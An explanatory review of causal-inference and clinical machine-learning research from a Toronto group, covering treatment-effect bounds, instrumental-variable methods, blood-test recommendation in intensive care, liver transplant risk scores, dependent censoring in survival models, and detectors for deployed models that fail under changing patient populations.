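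Assumptions weaker than ignorability can narrow the range of possible effects enough to be useful. In *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects with Implicit Generative Models*, Balazadeh, Syrgkanis and Krishnan (2022) give the example of an oncologist choosing a drug. Knowing that a drug substantially lowers the risk of the cancer progressing may be reason enough to prescribe it, even if the exact reduction is uncertain. A range of 5 to 25 percentage points, for example, would support prescribing the drug if a 5-point reduction outweighs the side effects. If the range were −5 to 25, the drug could also increase the risk, so the range wouldn't settle the decision, although it might justify a trial.

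Their method requires a causal graph that shows where hidden confounders may act. The method represents each variable with a neural network that takes the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. Variables with a hidden common cause share noise. Many such models can reproduce the observed data equally well but imply different effects, so the algorithm searches among models whose simulated data stay within a set distance of the real data, once for the smallest effect and once for the largest.

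When the treatment is continuous, such as a dose, a flexible network can maximise the difference in response between two doses by adding a narrow spike to the response curve at one of them. The spike hardly affects the fit to the data but makes the bound uselessly wide. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore optimise the curve's average slope, since the difference in response between two doses is the sum of the slopes between them. They also give some weight to slopes just outside the interval, so that the drop after a spike counts against the rise before it.

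In simulations, this approach gave tighter and more stable bounds than an earlier method that optimised the effect directly. The proof that the bounds become as tight as possible with unlimited data covers only linear models and assumes that the networks can represent the true process. Most of the experiments used synthetic data.

### Instrumental variables and IV-ICL

An instrumental variable shifts treatment, affects the outcome only through treatment, and is itself unconfounded. Suppose chance assigns the hospital's patients to two teams of doctors whose care differs only in that one team prescribes the drug more freely. The team is then an instrument. The following figures add up to the same totals as before.

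| Team | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes freely | 350 | 215 | 150 | 120 |
| Prescribes sparingly | 150 | 75 | 350 | 230 |

If all of the first team's 500 patients had received the drug, between 215 and 365 (43% to 73%) would have recovered. Because patients were split between the teams by chance, the same range applies to everyone. By the same reasoning, the second team's data imply that 46% to 76% would have recovered without the drug. The ATE therefore lies between −33 and +27 points. This range is 60 points wide instead of 100 and requires no assumption about how either team chose whom to treat, but it still does not show whether the drug helps.

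Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the tightest bounds for this kind of problem in the 1990s. These bounds are harder to estimate when there are many patient characteristics, and new settings need new formulas. In *IV-ICL*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026) instead trained a PFN on simulated datasets with a valid instrument and hidden confounding. The network outputs a posterior for the ATE among the patients in the dataset. Because the data don't determine the effect, this posterior spreads over the effects consistent with the data, rather than shrinking to a point as CausalPFN's should. The researchers use its 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles as the bounds. If the posterior were spread evenly from −33 to +27, for example, the reported bounds would be −32.7 and +26.7.

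The training objective heavily penalises the network for giving the true effect a very low probability, which encourages it to cover the whole range. Variational inference, a more common way of approximating a posterior, tends to cover only part of the range. On synthetic data where the exact bounds were known, IV-ICL's interval contained the full range in all ten runs, while the interval from a Bayesian method using variational inference never did.

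For a more realistic test, the researchers added a simulated instrument and a simulated, confounded choice of treatment to data from randomised trials, then kept only the participants whose simulated treatment matched the one they had received. This preserves the real outcomes and the trial's average effect. On a job-training trial, IV-ICL's intervals always contained that effect and were 44% as wide as the no-assumption bounds, while every other method's intervals sometimes missed it. On a trial of school class sizes with a weak instrument, IV-ICL's intervals were 23% as wide as the no-assumption bounds, compared with 66% to 82% for four methods based on Balke and Pearl's formulas.

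IV-ICL's narrower intervals may not be an improvement. Balke and Pearl's bounds are the tightest that the assumptions allow, so an interval a third as wide suggests either that the other methods' intervals were too wide or that IV-ICL's prior excluded effects consistent with the data. The test could not distinguish between these explanations, because an interval passed if it contained the trial's single estimate, whether or not it covered the whole range. Jung and colleagues, who also tested estimators of bounds, got the smallest endpoint errors by combining TabPFN with explicit procedures.

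The posterior's shape within the permitted range depends on the prior, no matter how much data there is. If most simulated treatments had effects near zero, the intervals would be too narrow. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore adjust the simulations so that the true effects range from −100 to +100 points. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee valid intervals when real data differ from the simulated data.

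## Clinical data and work with Toronto hospitals

Clinicians at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, University Health Network and Unity Health Toronto have co-written papers with Krishnan's group. Most of this research predicts outcomes or checks whether predictive models still work, but one project, ExOSITO, recommends which blood tests to order for a patient in intensive care.

### Ordering blood tests in intensive care

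Doctors often order more blood tests than their patients need. In *ExOSITO*, Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a sense of responsibility, the ease of ruling out a condition with a test, and pressure within medical hierarchies. Unneeded tests cost money, and frequent blood draws can make patients anaemic. The team's tool suggests which of ten common blood tests to order for the next day and leaves the decision to the doctor. The co-authors include Andre Amaral of Sunnybrook and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

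The paper treats the task as a causal bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, without planning for how the action will change later situations. Here the situation is the patient's condition, the action is any of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten tests, and the reward is the order's usefulness to the doctor. The problem is causal because the records contain only the orders that doctors placed, while the learner also needs the reward for orders they did not place. Some earlier systems used patients' survival as the reward. Ji and colleagues object that a blood test informs a doctor and does not itself change the patient's health. They use this formula instead:

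reward = expected change − β₁ · departures from the rules − β₂ · cost

The first term measures how far the results of the ordered tests are likely to differ from those of the past two days, on the view that doctors learn more from a changing value than a stable one. The last term uses the tests' relative prices, and β₁ and β₂ weight the two penalties.

The middle term is based on about 40 rules that the researchers wrote with senior doctors, using the medical literature. One rule requires a complete blood count and a clotting test if haemoglobin falls below 7. The rules set a minimum order for each patient, and the maximum is that minimum plus any other tests the doctors ordered at the time. An order loses reward for each required test it omits and for each test beyond the maximum.

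These limits are privileged information, which means the network learns from them in training but does not receive them when it makes a recommendation. Doctors could apply the rules directly, but the rules are basic and react mostly to extreme values. They would also be more useful to a doctor who knew the next day's values and could, for example, order a blood count before haemoglobin dropped. Past records include those values, but a doctor at the bedside has to guess them.

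The tool therefore includes a forecasting model, which takes 48 hours of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments and predicts the next 24. The network that chooses the tests uses both the history and the forecast. Clinicians would see the forecast beside the recommendation, for example a predicted fall in haemoglobin next to a suggested blood count. This would show them what information the network used, but not how much each part affected the recommendation. A further constraint makes the network less likely to choose tests that doctors rarely ordered for similar patients, because positivity may not hold in those cases.

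All the data came from public databases, and none came from Sunnybrook or any other Toronto hospital. MIMIC-IV supplied 57,212 intensive care stays from Boston, and HiRID supplied 32,216 from Switzerland. The table compares ExOSITO's orders with those the doctors placed.

| Data | Orders from | Expected change in results (higher is better) | Cost (1 = all ten tests) | Required tests missed, per order | Tests beyond the maximum, per order |
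|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Doctors | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Boston | ExOSITO | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Switzerland | Doctors | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Switzerland | ExOSITO | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

ExOSITO missed about half as many required tests as the doctors did, at a slightly lower cost. The paper's abstract describes the savings as coming "without omitting any vital lab orders", which seems inconsistent with the 0.67 and 0.50 in the table. The doctors' zeros in the last column are true by definition, since the maximum includes everything they ordered. On the Boston data, the cheaper version of a 2019 reinforcement learning system cost less than ExOSITO (0.62), but it departed from the limits 1.8 times per order, compared with 1.16 for ExOSITO.

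The comparison with doctors is weak evidence that the tool would improve care, because it scores them on a formula that the researchers wrote and then trained their own network to maximise. The formula also treats change as information, but a stable result can reassure a doctor, and a change that the model could forecast perfectly would not need a test. Researchers can sometimes use past records to estimate how well a new policy would have worked (off-policy evaluation). Ji and colleagues did not do this because the records don't measure how useful each test was and cover too few of the possible orders.

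The paper uses the language of potential outcomes but does not estimate how ordering a test affects a patient's health. It does not report any use in patient care. The researchers plan a silent trial, in which a tool runs in a hospital without influencing treatment, to collect clinicians' feedback and study how the tool fails.

### A risk score for liver transplant patients

The group's liver transplant study used Toronto patients' records. *Predicting Long-Term Allograft Survival in Liver Transplant Recipients* (Gao, Cooper et al., 2024) introduces a score for the risk that a transplanted liver will fail in the years after surgery. Krishnan shared senior authorship with Mamatha Bhat of University Health Network, which runs Canada's largest liver transplant programme.

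The researchers developed their models on a US registry of 82,959 recipients, keeping 15% for testing. They also tested the models, without retraining, on 3,356 recipients from University Health Network. Their score, the Model for Allograft Survival (MAS), is a weighted sum of six routine laboratory values, including bilirubin, albumin and a measure of clotting. They used the same six values in more complex models.

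The measure of accuracy is concordance, the chance that a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients loses the graft first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | US test patients | Toronto patients |
|---|---|---|
| MAS (weighted sum) | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| Random survival forest | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| Survival transformer | 0.819 | 0.776 |
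| DeepHit (neural network) | 0.828 | 0.749 |

DeepHit was the most accurate model on the US patients and the least accurate on the Toronto ones. A team that tested only on held-out US patients would have had reason to choose it. The Toronto data contain only 179 graft failures, and the confidence intervals for MAS and the forest overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But DeepHit's interval (0.725 to 0.769) is well below MAS's (0.832 to 0.862).

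MAS is a predictive model. Albumin has a negative weight in the score, so patients with less of this protein get a higher predicted risk. Giving a patient albumin would not necessarily protect the graft, because a low level may be a sign of a failing liver rather than a cause. Gao and colleagues say the score cannot be interpreted causally without further assumptions, and they tell clinicians to be cautious about using it to recommend treatments. They tested the score on past records and do not report that any clinic has used it.

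### Patients who leave a study early

Survival data are usually incomplete because some patients leave a study and others are still alive when it ends. Researchers know only that these patients survived up to a certain date. Statisticians call this censoring. Most methods assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the time of leaving is unrelated to the time of death.

*Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (Foomani, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sicker patients who leave a drug study to try other treatments. Suppose that 100 patients start a drug and 30 leave almost at once. Of the 70 who stay, 14 die within a year, or 20%. A standard method assumes that the 30 fared no worse than the rest, and estimates that 80% of all the patients survived the year. If 15 of the 30 died within the year, the true figure is 71%. The problem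 resembles confounding, because unrecorded sickness affects both who leaves and who dies. Researchers cannot detect it from the data, since they see only a patient's death or departure, whichever comes first.

The method of Foomani and colleagues models the two times separately and joins them with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one:

P(death after t and leaving after s) = C(P(death after t), P(leaving after s))

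All three probabilities are for patients with the same characteristics. Suppose that 80% of them would live beyond a year and 70% would not leave within a year. If the two times are unrelated, C multiplies the probabilities, and 56% would do both. If the patients who would leave first are also those who would die first, the share rises to as much as 70%. The method learns a single parameter that sets the strength of this link, along with two neural networks, one for each time.

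In simulations with linked times, the method estimated survival curves more accurately than a model that made the standard assumption of no link, and the advantage grew with the strength of the link. The researchers also artificially censored two non-medical datasets, one on steel and one on aerofoil noise. With a strong link, their method explained 51% and 48% of the variation in the outcomes, against 34% and 33% for the standard model. They did not test it on patient records. The user has to choose the type of copula from knowledge of the subject. The Clayton copula, for example, makes the link stronger at later times, while the Frank copula keeps it more even.

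Dependent censoring can also distort the evaluation of a model. In one simulation, Foomani and colleagues scored the model that had generated the data. Its concordance was 0.61 on complete data but appeared to be 0.69 on data with strongly dependent censoring. This matters for the liver study, in which about 94% of the US patients were censored. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that MAS does not account for dependent censoring.

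### SurvivalPFN

*SurvivalPFN* (Qi, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach behind CausalPFN to survival data. Each simulated training dataset has a time of death (or another event) and a time of censoring for every individual. The transformer receives only the earlier of the two times, as in real data, and learns to predict the distribution of event times for new individuals.

The researchers compared 21 methods on 61 datasets from public collections, textbooks, software packages and recent papers. SurvivalPFN had the best median rank over five measures and was nearly as fast as the fastest method. It did especially well on datasets with fewer than 500 individuals, but its relative performance declined as datasets grew. Several older methods, including random survival forests and DeepSurv, ranked higher on concordance. A hospital that only needs to rank its patients by risk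 might therefore prefer one of those.

In the simulated data, event and censoring times are independent among individuals with the same characteristics. Qi and colleagues say that the method is not valid when this assumption fails, the situation the copula method was designed for. They suggest adding copulas to the simulations in future work. Their paper is a benchmark study and reports no clinical use.

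SurvivalPFN is a predictive model and does not estimate treatment effects, though Krishnan lists it on his University of Toronto homepage among his group's "causal foundation models", along with CausalPFN and IV-ICL. The homepage also lists *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, a 2024 paper that estimates causal effects from written text.

### Detecting failure without new outcomes

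A model that worked when a hospital installed it may fail later because the patients have changed. The hospital can check this directly by comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes, but these can take months or years to appear, and some need an expert to label them. Comparing new patients' characteristics with those of earlier patients is quicker, but it raises false alarms because many changes do not make a model less accurate.

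Detectron, which Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Krishnan published in 2023, uses disagreement between models to detect when new patients differ from those in the training data. It trains a small group of models to disagree with the original model on a batch of new patients while still agreeing with it on the training data. These two goals conflict when the new patients resemble the old ones, so the models can disagree more easily when the patients are different. Detectron raises an alarm when the models disagree more than they do on patients similar to those in the training data.

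Detectron has to keep the original training data and train new models for every check. This takes computing power, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from storing the data indefinitely. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed D3M to avoid both. Its last layer produces a distribution over possible outputs for each patient, from which D3M can draw many alternative sets of predictions. For each set k, it computes the share of the m patients in the batch whose prediction differs from the model's usual one, and keeps the largest share:

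φ = maxₖ (number of differing predictions in set k) / m

Before deployment, D3M does this for many batches of familiar patients to measure how large φ normally gets. For example, if φ stays below 12% in 95% of those batches, a new batch with a φ of 18% would trigger an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of patients admitted to general internal medicine wards, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They first trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best competing methods.

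The researchers thus constructed the harmful change, while the change that occurred naturally in these records was harmless. They withheld the dataset's name. Two authors, Amol Verma and Fahad Razak, work at Unity Health Toronto, but the patients may have been treated elsewhere. The researchers suggest that hospitals could log D3M's alerts for staff to review, but they do not report that any hospital has done so.

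D3M's advantage over Detectron is mainly practical. On three public benchmarks, each with batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases, Detectron detected more failures in six of the nine comparisons. D3M's results also varied more between runs. With batches of 50 patients from a heart disease dataset, D3M detected 69% of failures on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

PFNs such as TabPFN need a different monitor, because the same network serves every dataset and retraining it takes too much compute. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain only the output layers to predict known outcomes for a set of familiar patients while contradicting the network's earlier predictions for a new batch. These goals conflict more when the new batch is also familiar, which keeps the error on the known outcomes high. An unusually low error therefore suggests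 that the batch is unfamiliar and triggers an alarm.

The researchers tested this method, CALD, on 14 public datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. For six of the seven harmful changes, CALD detected at least 99% of the affected batches with whichever PFN worked better. On the heart disease data, it detected 71%. However, a user would have to choose the PFN in advance, and the researchers set the learning rate for each dataset using examples of the changes CALD was meant to detect. They report that average detection was similar with a fixed rate.

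CALD was less reliable on harmless changes, though it struck a better balance overall than the 15 methods Nguyen and colleagues compared it with. On a dataset on hospital readmission of diabetic patients, it raised false alarms for at least 92% of the batches, even though the model had become slightly more accurate. They attribute this to a limit of any monitor that uses only patients' characteristics, which can detect that the mix of patients has changed but not always whether the change affects the cases the model gets wrong.

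The same limit matters when doctors change how they treat patients. If a new drug halves deaths among patients whose recorded characteristics are the same as before, a model trained on older records will overestimate their risk. Nothing in those characteristics would trigger an alarm from D3M or CALD until the hospital compared the predictions with actual outcomes.
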